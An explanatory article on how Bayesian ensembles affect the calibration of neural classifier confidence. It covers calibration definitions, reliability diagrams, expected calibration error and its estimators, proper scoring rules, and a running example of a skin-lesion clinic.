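# How Bayesian ensembles affect the calibration of neural classifier confidence

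## What confidence and calibration mean for a neural classifier

A neural classifier is a neural network that takes an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, and assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list. People usually act on the label with the highest probability, and often use that probability to judge how far to trust the label. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match how often the labels are right. Ordinary training tends to produce probabilities that are too high. A widely recommended remedy is a Bayesian ensemble, which averages the probabilities of many networks.

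Suppose a clinic sorts images of skin lesions with a classifier, which gives its top label a probability of 0.95 on 1,000 of the images. The clinic would expect about 50 of these labels to be wrong, but 200 are, so the classifier is right only 80% of the time on these images. Suppose also that a dermatologist's review costs 1 unit per image and catches every mistake, while a missed mistake costs 10. If the probability of 0.95 were correct, skipping the review would cost an average of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 per image, which is less than the cost of the review. With the same labels but the true error rate, skipping it costs an average of 10 × 0.20 = 2 per image, so the clinic should have sent all 1,000 images to the dermatologist.

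*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes real settings where decisions depend on a network's confidence. A hospital might pass a case to a doctor when a diagnostic network's confidence is low. A self-driving car might rely on its other sensors to decide when to brake if the camera network has low confidence about whether there is an obstacle. Both rules fail if confidence is high on cases the network gets wrong.

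### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ labels outputs $K$ real numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$, called logits. They can be of any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p(y = k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive and the division makes the terms sum to one. For three labels with logits 5, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006.

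The classifier's decision $\hat y(x)$ is the label with the highest probability, and its confidence $r(x)$ is that probability:

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_y \, p(y \mid x), \qquad r(x) = \max_y \, p(y \mid x)$$

In the example, the decision is the first label and the confidence is 0.947. Halving all three logits lowers the confidence to 0.766, and doubling the original logits raises it to 0.997, but the decision stays the same. The decision depends only on which logit is largest, while the confidence depends on the gaps between them. Two networks can therefore make the same decision on every input, and so have the same accuracy, but differ greatly in confidence. Softmax ensures that the outputs have the form of probabilities, but only testing on data can show whether decisions made with a confidence of 0.947 are correct about 94.7% of the time.

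### Perfect calibration

The definition here follows Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, a doctoral thesis from King's College London. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if

$$\Pr\left[\, y = \hat y(x) \mid r(x) = r \,\right] = r \quad \text{for every } r \in [0, 1]$$

where $y$ is the true label and the probability is over new examples from the same distribution as the training data. In the gloss of Guo and colleagues, of 100 decisions with confidence 0.8, one expects 80 to be right. A classifier is overconfident where its confidence is above its accuracy and underconfident where it is below. The clinic's classifier is overconfident at 0.95.

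Calibration must hold for every $r$ because overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others in the average. For example, a classifier might have confidence 0.95 on half its inputs and 0.65 on the other half, with an accuracy of 80% on both halves. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, but it is overconfident on the first half and underconfident on the second.

Calibration is also defined over groups of decisions, so a single confident mistake does not show that a classifier is miscalibrated. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show a photograph that an image classifier mislabelled "stone wall" with a probability of 87.63%. A perfectly calibrated classifier would be wrong about 12 times in every 100 decisions at that confidence. Defining calibration over groups also limits its use for individual cases.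 As Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, a patient cares how reliable a test is in her own case, which an average over many patients may not describe.

The calibration condition cannot be checked exactly on a finite test set, because confidence is continuous and almost no two examples share the same value. Measures such as the reliability diagram and the expected calibration error therefore group examples with similar confidence.

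Calibration also differs from accuracy. Huang gives the standard example of a model that ignores its input and assigns a probability of $1/K$ to each of $K$ equally common classes. With ten classes, its confidence is always 0.1 and it is right 10% of the time, however it breaks the tie. It is perfectly calibrated but useless. A classifier can also be always right but poorly calibrated, for example if its confidence is always 0.6. A calibration figure therefore means little without the accuracy, and a method that improves calibration by flattening every prediction towards $1/K$ does not make the classifier more useful.

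### Training a single network

Training sets the network's parameters, which can run to many millions and which form one long vector $\theta$. Each value of $\theta$ gives a different function from inputs to probabilities, $p(y \mid x, \theta)$. The usual procedure looks for the vector that minimizes the cross-entropy loss on the training data $D$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta \mid D) = -\sum_{(x, y) \in D} \log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

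Each training example adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the example's true label. A probability of 0.95 adds 0.05, 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.01 adds 4.6. Training produces one fixed parameter vector $\hat\theta$, and every later prediction is $p(y \mid x, \hat\theta)$. This is a single network, which statisticians also call a frequentist network.

In principle, cross-entropy should produce good calibration. Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that the expected loss is lowest only when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. Suppose the clinic's images have just two possible labels and the top one is correct 80% of the time. Giving the top label a probability of 0.8 results in an average loss of 0.50 on new images, while an overconfident 0.95 raises the loss to 0.64.

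Training, however, minimizes the loss on the training set, and a large network can classify nearly all of its training examples correctly. Once it does, raising its confidence further lowers the training loss, even if its accuracy on new examples stays at 80%. Guo and colleagues link the overconfidence they measured in networks of the time to this effect.

Huang gives two assumptions that must hold for a single network's probabilities to match the true ones. First, the model must be well specified, meaning that some vector $\theta^*$ exists for which $p(y \mid x, \theta^*)$ is the true conditional distribution of the labels. Second, there must be enough data for training to land close to $\theta^*$. Both assumptions fail in practice, and the Bayesian approach mainly addresses the failure of the second.

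### The Bayesian alternative

With limited data, many different parameter vectors fit the training set about equally well. Training a single network picks one of them, while the Bayesian approach keeps them all and gives each a weight.

The prior $p(\theta)$ is a probability distribution over parameter vectors, chosen before seeing the data. The likelihood $p(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the training labels, given their inputs, if $\theta$ were correct; for independent examples it is the product of the terms $p(y \mid x, \theta)$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over parameter vectors in the light of the data:

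$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)} \;\propto\; e^{-\mathcal{L}(\theta \mid D)}\, p(\theta)$$

The last form holds because cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the likelihood. If two vectors have equal prior density and their training losses differ by 1, their posterior densities differ by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. Under a flat prior, ordinary training therefore searches for the highest point of the posterior. A flat prior leaves that point at the maximum of the likelihood, as *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) notes, but it can still strongly affect an average over the whole posterior.

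That average is the Bayesian prediction:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

The classifier's decision is then the label with the highest probability in the averaged distribution, and its confidence is that probability. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, trace this treatment of neural networks to David MacKay in 1992 and Radford Neal in 1995. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe the averaging formula as just the sum and product rules of probability. They treat a single network as a crude version of the same calculation, with the whole posterior concentrated at its peak.

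In a toy example, the posterior contains only three parameter vectors, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which give the label "malignant" probabilities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40 on some image. The single network uses the first vector, so its confidence is 0.95. The weighted average over all three is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.765. On another image, the vectors might give probabilities of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.94, and the weighted average would be 0.951, almost the same as the single network's confidence.

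### Two kinds of uncertainty

A probability below 1 can come from randomness in the labels or from ignorance about the parameters. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin and a Swahili word. Before a toss, heads and tails are equally likely, and further study can't change that. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but can look it up in a dictionary. Uncertainty about the coin is called aleatoric, and uncertainty about the word is called epistemic.

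In the predictive average, each $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ represents randomness in the labels. If a blurred image really could show either of two conditions, a good network will give each about 0.5 whatever its exact parameters. Uncertainty about the parameters, called epistemic uncertainty, appears as disagreement between different values of $\theta$. The average combines both kinds of uncertainty, so it is 0.5 if every plausible network gives 0.5, and also if half of them give 1 and half give 0. More training data would resolve the disagreement in the second case but wouldn't change the first. Gillis and Trappenberg note that with infinite data the posterior concentrates and the epistemic uncertainty disappears.

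Bayesians often argue that the distinction does not matter to someone who only wants a well-calibrated number and is forced to choose, since the odds are the same either way. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant in such cases. The distinction matters more when one can postpone the choice or collect more data. It is also less firm than the coin and dictionary examples suggest. Two classes may overlap when the classifier has one measurement per example but separate cleanly once it has a second, so apparently irreducible randomness can be due to a missing feature. Gillis and Trappenberg even call the distinction a modeling convention.

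Hüllermeier and Waegeman further divide epistemic uncertainty into uncertainty about which model in the chosen family is best and uncertainty about whether the family is the right one. This matters for Bayesian ensembles because a posterior over the parameters of one architecture covers only the first kind. It gives weight only to networks that the architecture can express, so if the truth lies outside that set, more data won't help the posterior find it.

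### The claim and its condition

Proponents of Bayesian ensembles argue that a single parameter vector discards all uncertainty about the parameters, which makes confidence too high on exactly those inputs where other vectors, equally compatible with the data, would have given different answers. Averaging over the posterior restores that uncertainty. Wilson and Izmailov write that the "fundamental reason for miscalibration is ignoring epistemic uncertainty". They expect the largest gains where the data leave the parameters most uncertain, which they consider normal for modern networks. They expect almost no difference from a single network where the posterior has a sharp peak and predictions hardly vary across it. Huang is more guarded and writes that averaging "can" produce better-calibrated predictions.

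The Bayesian predictive distribution $p(y \mid x, D)$ is perfectly calibrated if the true parameters are a random draw from the prior and the labels follow the likelihood. Under these assumptions, $p(y \mid x, D)$ is the actual probability of label $y$ given everything observed, so a decision with confidence $r$ is right with probability $r$. This guarantee is an average over many problems drawn from the prior, so it need not hold for any one of them. A single network is not guaranteed to be calibrated even under these assumptions, because $p(y \mid x, \hat\theta)$ leaves out the spread of the posterior.

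In real problems, the prior and likelihood are not known, and Huang, an advocate of the Bayesian approach, writes that its calibration benefits depend on a well-specified model. If the prior or likelihood is wrong, the Bayesian prediction may be no better than a single network's. Wilson and Izmailov, also advocates, concede a related limitation, which is that Bayesian averaging assumes exactly one parameter vector is correct and averages only because the data do not yet determine which one. If a combination of several is correct, the average can appear to get worse as data accumulate and the posterior collapses onto one of them. They reply that modern networks are flexible enough for this collapse to be desirable in many cases.

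Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, uses a theorem to argue that Bayesian averaging can be suboptimal for prediction when no single parameter vector matches the truth. The Bayesian posterior minimizes a bound on the average loss of the individual networks, but the user cares about the loss of their averaged prediction, which is never larger and can be much smaller. As the data grow, the posterior concentrates on the best single vector, and averaging stops having any effect. This is optimal if that vector is the truth. Otherwise, some mixture of vectors may well predict better, and Bayes' rule moves away from it. Masegosa illustrates this with a straight-line fit that assumes less noise than the data contain. The posterior concentrates on the best line and the predictions stay too narrow, whereas a wider spread over lines matches the data better.

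A flexible network is less likely than a straight line to exclude the truth, but with that flexibility, many different networks fit the training data perfectly. For this reason, *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) suggests that even the exact Bayesian prediction may be poorly calibrated. Practitioners cannot compute the exact prediction for a network of realistic size because the integral is intractable, so they use an approximate posterior instead. In practice, ensembles do not always improve calibration, which Huang, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference*, attribute to these computational limits and to misspecification.

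## Measuring calibration with a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram groups test cases with similar confidence and plots how often the classifier is right in each group. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. Both depend on the choice of groups and are noisy on test sets of ordinary size.

### Building the diagram

The procedure has five steps:

1. Hold out labelled data that played no part in training the classifier, choosing its settings or correcting its confidence.
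2. Run the classifier on every held-out case. Record its confidence, and a 1 if the chosen label is right or a 0 if it is wrong.
3. Sort the cases by confidence and divide them into groups.
4. Compute the average confidence and the accuracy of each group.
5. Plot accuracy against average confidence and add the diagonal, where the two are equal.

The classifier is overconfident where the points lie below the diagonal and underconfident where they lie above it.

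Suppose the clinic tests a classifier with two labels, benign and malignant, on 1,000 held-out images. With two labels, confidence is never below 0.5. The clinic divides the range at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9:

| Confidence range | Cases | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.016 |
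| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.035 |

All four points lie below the diagonal, so the classifier looks overconfident throughout.

The horizontal position of each point affects how large the gap looks. Many diagrams use bars that span the whole range of a group, and readers tend to compare the top of the bar with the diagonal at the bar's centre. For the last group the centre is 0.95, so the gap looks like 0.04 when it is really 0.07. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, propose tilting the top of each bar so that it runs parallel to the diagonal. The vertical distance between the two is then the true gap at every point along the bar. Printing the group sizes under the plot also helps, since half of the clinic's cases are in one group.

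### Expected calibration error

ECE is the average gap, weighted by group size. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\, \bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

where $B$ is the number of groups, $n_b$ is the number of cases in group $b$, $N$ is the total, and $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. For the clinic, ECE is 0.005 + 0.016 + 0.020 + 0.035 = 0.076.

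The absolute value discards the direction of the error. If the classifier had been right on 96% of the third group, ECE would still be 0.076, even though it would be underconfident there. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part that add up to the total. In the clinic's case, the overconfident part is 0.076 and the underconfident part is 0.

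Some researchers square the gaps before averaging them, which gives large gaps more weight, and many then take the square root. The clinic's average squared gap is 0.0060, and its root is 0.077. This root is close to the average unsquared gap because the four gaps are similar in size. The two measures generally differ, so ECE figures are comparable only if they use the same version.

### Sampling noise

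Each group's accuracy is estimated from a limited number of cases. If the accuracy is $a$ and the group has $n$ cases, the standard error is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. For the clinic's first group this is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 100} = 0.05$, the same size as the gap. A perfectly calibrated classifier would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. In the last group the standard error is only 0.013, so the gap of 0.07 is more than five standard errors. The clinic therefore has good evidence that the classifier is overconfident when its confidence is above 0.9, but almost none when it is around 0.55.

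Noise also pushes ECE upwards, because a chance deviation in either direction counts as a positive gap. Suppose the clinic's classifier were perfectly calibrated, with the same groups and confidences. The gaps would have standard deviations of 0.050, 0.032, 0.025 and 0.006. The average absolute value of a normal variable is about 0.8 of its standard deviation, so the expected gaps would be 0.040, 0.026, 0.020 and 0.005. Weighted by group size, they give an expected ECE of about 0.016. The observed 0.076 is well above this, but an ECE of 0.016 on these data would not be evidence of miscalibration. Splitting each group into four equal parts would double the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier to 0.031.

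Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this effect by simulation, using the squared version of ECE. They generated artificial outcomes for confidences distributed like those of real image classifiers, so they knew the true calibration error. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated classifiers, because ECE cannot fall below zero to offset overestimates. This complicates comparisons between two good methods, because noise makes up a larger part of the better one's score.

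Roelofs and colleagues used a simulation with confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1 to estimate how much data it takes to detect miscalibration. Detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

Comparing average confidence with overall accuracy is a cruder check, but it can be much more sensitive. The clinic's classifier has an average confidence of 0.857 and an overall accuracy of 0.781. If it were perfectly calibrated, the difference would have a standard error of 0.010, so the observed difference of 0.076 is more than seven standard errors. This check works well when confidence is too high in every group or too low in every group, but it misses errors that cancel between groups.

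Ji, Logan and colleagues (2020), in *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers*, add Bayesian error bars to the diagram. They start with a weak prior for each group's accuracy, centred on the group's average confidence $s$ and worth only two cases. If the classifier is right on $c$ of $n$ cases, the posterior is

$$\mathrm{Beta}\bigl(2s + c,\; 2(1-s) + n - c\bigr)$$

For the clinic's first group, the middle 95% of this distribution runs from about 0.40 to 0.60 and includes the group's confidence of 0.55. For the last group, it runs from about 0.88 to 0.93 and excludes the group's confidence of 0.98.

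Ji and colleagues drew such diagrams for image and text classifiers on five data sets. With the full test sets, the intervals lay mostly below the diagonal on all five, which indicates overconfidence. With 100 test cases, the intervals were too wide to show whether any classifier was miscalibrated. With 1,000 cases, the data were sufficient to show miscalibration in only one, a network trained on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. That network was reliably overconfident in every group with confidence above 0.3, but the other four classifiers might still have been well calibrated.

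The same posteriors give a distribution for ECE, obtained by repeatedly drawing an accuracy for each group and computing ECE from the draws. On 100 CIFAR-100 cases, the ordinary ECE was far above its value on the full test set of 10,000. The Bayesian distribution was wide but gave the full-test-set value some probability.

### Choosing the groups

Using a few large groups reduces noise but can hide miscalibration. Nixon and colleagues give an extreme example in which a classifier is wrong on all 450 cases where its confidence is 0.52 and right on all 550 cases where its confidence is 0.58. If the groups are 0.1 wide, all 1,000 cases fall into the same one, with an average confidence of 0.553 and an accuracy of 0.55, so ECE is 0.003. With a group boundary at 0.55, ECE would be 0.465.

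Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that, with unlimited data, grouping can lower the measured calibration error but not raise it. They also prove that for any fixed set of groups there are data on which the grouped error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They found an underestimate on real photographs too, when they tested an image classifier on 25,000 images from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, after correcting its confidence on other data. Fifteen groups gave a calibration error of about 0.02, but with finer groups they found that the true error was at least twice as high. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) also reports underestimates with 15 groups for some networks and data sets.

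Noise can therefore make ECE too high, and cancellation can make it too low. Using more groups increases the error from noise but reduces the error from cancellation. According to Kängsepp and colleagues, most people use 10, 15 or 20 groups. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of groups that gives the least bias grows with the size of the test set. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) cites a rule that the number of groups should be proportional to the cube root of the number of cases. With a constant of 1, that means 10 groups for 1,000 cases and about 22 for 10,000. Kängsepp and colleagues instead suggest using cross-validation to estimate group accuracies on part of the test set and choose the number of groups that best predicts the outcomes in the rest.

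The next choice is between groups of equal width, each covering the same range of confidence, and groups of equal size, each containing the same number of cases. Equal-width groups are easier to read, but Nixon and colleagues note that neural classifiers are usually very confident, so only one or two groups typically determine most of the ECE. Using equal sizes puts more groups where the cases are and avoids nearly empty ones. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-size groups consistently gave less bias than equal-width groups. But an equal-size group can cover a wide range of confidence where cases are sparse, which leaves more room for errors to cancel.

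The standard error gives a sensible minimum count for each group. If accuracy is about 0.8, a gap of 0.10 is two standard errors in a group of 64 cases, and a gap of 0.05 is two standard errors in a group of 256. Merging a group that is too small with its neighbour is better than dropping it, because dropping it removes cases from the assessment. Groups of about 20 cases are too small for a reliable ECE. Chatterjee and Barber used groups of this size on four classifiers that label product reviews as positive or negative, and the estimates stayed too high even with thousands of reviews.

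These choices can change which method looks best. Nixon and colleagues ranked eight ways of correcting one network's confidence on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, and repeated the ranking with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 groups. The average correlation between rankings was 0.37 with equal-width groups and 0.59 with equal-size groups, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The order was more stable with equal-size groups, but it still often changed with the number of groups.

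Roelofs and colleagues tested whether calibration estimators could identify the best of three correction methods for each of ten image networks. ECE with 15 equal-width groups identified the best method for three networks. Their own estimator, which keeps adding equal-size groups as long as accuracy rises with confidence, did so for seven. Ten networks is a small sample, and the "best" method was determined from curves fitted to the data, so the exact proportions deserve little weight. But ECE was wrong for most of the networks, which makes it a poor basis for choosing between methods whose ECEs differ by a percentage point.

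### Corrected and smooth estimators

One can subtract the expected effect of noise. The bias-corrected estimator, which Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology, replaces each squared gap with

$$\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr)^2 - \frac{\mathrm{acc}(b)\,\bigl(1 - \mathrm{acc}(b)\bigr)}{n_b - 1}$$

For the clinic's first group, both terms are 0.0025, so the corrected gap is zero. Over all four groups, the average squared gap falls from 0.0060 to 0.0052, and its square root from 0.077 to 0.072. The correction matters more for a better-calibrated classifier or a smaller test set. In an experiment on artificial data with a true error of zero, *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) found the corrected estimates closer to zero than the plain ones. The correction removes noise but does not account for errors that cancel within a group.

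Smooth estimators avoid fixed bin boundaries by estimating the accuracy at each confidence from a weighted average of nearby cases, but they still require a choice of how wide a range to average over. Berta and colleagues describe smooth ECE, a 2024 method that sets this width automatically, but note that it measures a smoothed quantity rather than the ordinary calibration error. Roelofs and colleagues tested an older smooth estimator and found that, of the estimators they compared, it had the least bias for perfectly calibrated classifiers but the most for realistic ones.

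Chatterjee and Barber's estimator, rankECE, needs neither groups nor a width. Sort the cases by confidence, let $r_i$ be the confidence of case $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then compute

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} (c_i - r_i)(c_{i+1} - r_{i+1})$$

Neighbours have almost the same confidence, so if the classifier is miscalibrated at that confidence, both factors tend to have the same sign and their product is positive on average. The random parts of the two outcomes are independent and average out, so the average product estimates the squared calibration error. On the four review classifiers, this estimate was closer than the grouped estimates to a reference value from 50,000 reviews.

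Chatterjee and Barber also turn rankECE into a test for perfect calibration, but the test is not always sensitive. With the clinic's confidences, it would reject calibration at the 5% level only if the score reached about 0.007, and the expected score is at most about 0.006. The test could easily miss overconfidence that is obvious from comparing average confidence with accuracy.

Berta and colleagues' estimator, V-ECE, instead learns a correction to the classifier's probabilities on four fifths of the test set and measures how much the correction reduces a suitable loss on the remaining fifth. It repeats this for each fifth and averages the results. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, there is nothing to correct. A poorly learned correction makes the estimate too low on average, so V-ECE tends to understate the calibration error, unlike ECE, which tends to overstate it.

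Berta and colleagues compared estimators using the predictions of 176 two-label classifiers, mostly well calibrated, and new outcomes generated with a known calibration error. Most estimators that fit and measure the error on the same cases overestimated it in 69–98% of trials, compared with 13–34% for versions of V-ECE. But ordinary ECE with 15 equal-size groups was about as accurate overall as the standard V-ECE, and the estimators that reuse the same cases were better for ranking classifiers by calibration. V-ECE was clearly better for assessing all the probabilities together when there were three or more labels. ECE with equal-size groups remains a reasonable default for confidence alone, which is a two-label problem because each prediction is either right or wrong.

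No estimator of calibration error works for every classifier. Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem that, without assumptions about how accuracy varies with confidence, the worst-case bias of any estimator stays above a fixed amount however large the test set is. In practice, researchers assume that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (Gruber, 2025) offers a way to compare estimators of squared calibration error on real data and tune their settings, using separate data for tuning and final measurement.

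### Intervals for ECE

Intervals for ECE usually come from the bootstrap, which draws $N$ cases from the test set with replacement, recomputes ECE, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and reports the middle 95% of the results. But each resample adds noise to that already in the test set. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with the clinic's groups, the true ECE is zero, but the estimates average 0.016 on the original data and about 0.022 on the resamples. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, found that bootstrap intervals contain the true value less often than they should, especially when the calibration error is small.

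The standard theory behind the bootstrap requires an estimator that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, but the absolute gap has a kink at zero, where the gap of a well-calibrated classifier lies. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) derives intervals for the absolute version of the error by smoothing out the kink. Sun and colleagues use the bias-corrected estimator of the squared version, which has a different sampling distribution for calibrated and miscalibrated classifiers, and build an interval that allows for both. If this interval includes zero, the test data cannot distinguish the classifier from a calibrated one. For a classifier like the clinic's, whose ECE is far above the noise floor, a bootstrap interval is still a usable rough guide.

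### The classes not chosen

ECE uses only the probability of the chosen label. This loses no information when there are two labels, since their probabilities sum to 1, but it can lose a lot when there are more. Kumar and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. The doctor cares whether the 10% is correct, but ECE uses only the 50%.

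A class-wise version treats each class as its own yes-or-no question, measures the calibration of the probability for that class on all cases, and averages over the classes. When there are many classes, most of the probabilities are close to zero. Nixon and colleagues warn that these can dominate the result, so they suggest leaving out those below a threshold such as 0.01.

Pooling the classes can hide errors even when only the chosen labels are measured. Ji and colleagues found that both accuracy and ECE varied widely between the classes a network predicted, and that the less accurate classes tended to be worse calibrated. Nixon and colleagues show that pooling can also reverse a comparison between two corrections. They corrected an ImageNet classifier by histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its group on held-out data, once with all classes pooled and once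 separately for each class. The pooled correction had the lower ordinary ECE, at 0.0147 against 0.0831. When they computed ECE within each class and then averaged, the separate correction had the lower error, at 0.1561 against 0.1810.

### Log loss and the Brier score

ECE also doesn't measure how useful the confidences are. Suppose another classifier makes the same decisions on the clinic's 1,000 images but always has a confidence of 0.781, its overall accuracy. Its ECE is zero, but the clinic can't use its confidence to tell the images it gets right 91% of the time from those it gets right no more than half the time.

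Proper scoring rules detect this loss. A proper scoring rule is a score that is best on average when the reported probabilities are the true ones. The two most common are log loss, which is the cross-entropy from training averaged over test cases, and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (r_i - c_i)^2$$

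This form of the Brier score is for two labels. With more than two, researchers usually sum the squared differences over all the labels. Some authors also do this with two labels, which doubles the score. Lower is better for both scores, and neither requires grouping the predictions.

The Brier score splits into a calibration term and a remainder. Take all cases with confidence $r$, and let $a$ be the accuracy on them. A fraction $a$ of these cases contribute $(1-r)^2$ each and the rest contribute $r^2$, so their average is

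$$a(1-r)^2 + (1-a)r^2 = (r-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

The term $(r-a)^2$ is the squared calibration error. The term $a(1-a)$ is the uncertainty that would remain if the confidence were corrected to $a$. This term is small when $a$ is close to 0 or 1, which happens when the classifier separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Averaging both terms over all values of $r$ gives the decomposition of the whole score. Berta and colleagues give the general result that proper scoring rules always split into a calibration error and a remainder of this kind.

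If every image in a group has the group's average confidence, the clinic's scores are as follows:

| Classifier | ECE | Brier score | Calibration term | Remaining uncertainty | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's classifier | 0.076 | 0.156 | 0.006 | 0.150 | 0.508 |
| Constant confidence of 0.781 | 0 | 0.171 | 0 | 0.171 | 0.526 |

The constant classifier is perfectly calibrated on these data but does worse than the original classifier on both proper scores. Correcting the original confidences to 0.50, 0.62, 0.76 and 0.91 would be better than either classifier, with an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.150.

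Log loss is much more sensitive to mistakes at very high confidence. A wrong decision at a confidence of 0.98 adds $-\log 0.02 = 3.9$ to the sum, while one at 0.55 adds 0.8. The calibration term of the clinic's log loss is 0.044, and the group with confidence 0.98 accounts for about three quarters of that term but less than half of the ECE. A few confident errors, or a few wrong labels in the test set, can therefore dominate a comparison by log loss. The Brier score is less sensitive to such cases because no single case can add more than 1.

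Neither score can replace ECE, because each mixes calibration with how well the classifier separates the cases. For example, a third classifier could be right on 90% of the images and always have a confidence of 0.98. Its Brier score of 0.096 and log loss of 0.409 would both be better than the clinic's, but its ECE of 0.080 would be slightly worse. Someone who saw only the proper scores might think it was better calibrated, when the whole improvement comes from its accuracy.

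## How well calibrated single networks are

The case for Bayesian ensembles assumes that a single network is overconfident. This was true of most networks researchers tested in 2017. The assumption is less safe now because some large pre-trained networks are underconfident on familiar data. In both cases, dividing the logits by one fitted number often removes most of the calibration error.

### The 2017 measurements

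Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found in 2005 that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues tested much larger networks. They trained image classifiers of several designs on six sets of photographs, and text classifiers on news articles and film reviews. ECE was typically between 0.04 and 0.10. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an ECE of 0.049, while a 110-layer ResNet, a newer design, had an ECE of 0.165. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

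Guo and colleagues then varied the network design. Adding layers to a ResNet, or filters to each layer, raised ECE substantially even where it reduced the error rate. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, improved calibration, and ECE kept falling as the penalty grew well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Designers at the time were using less weight decay than before, so several trends were raising confidence at the same time. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown what causes the miscalibration.

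### How training pushes confidence past accuracy

Suppose a two-label network classifies every training example correctly and 80% of test examples, and that the gap between its two logits is the same on every example. Doubling the weights of its last layer doubles the gap without changing any decision. The table shows the average log loss as this happens:

| Gap between logits | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss |
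|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.527 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.818 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 1.600 |

The training loss keeps falling as the gap widens, but the test loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39, where confidence matches the accuracy of 0.8.

Real training runs show a similar pattern, except that accuracy may still be rising slowly. Guo and colleagues plotted one run in which a 110-layer ResNet's log loss on CIFAR-100 test images rose late in training while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping at the lowest test loss would have given better probabilities but more classification errors.

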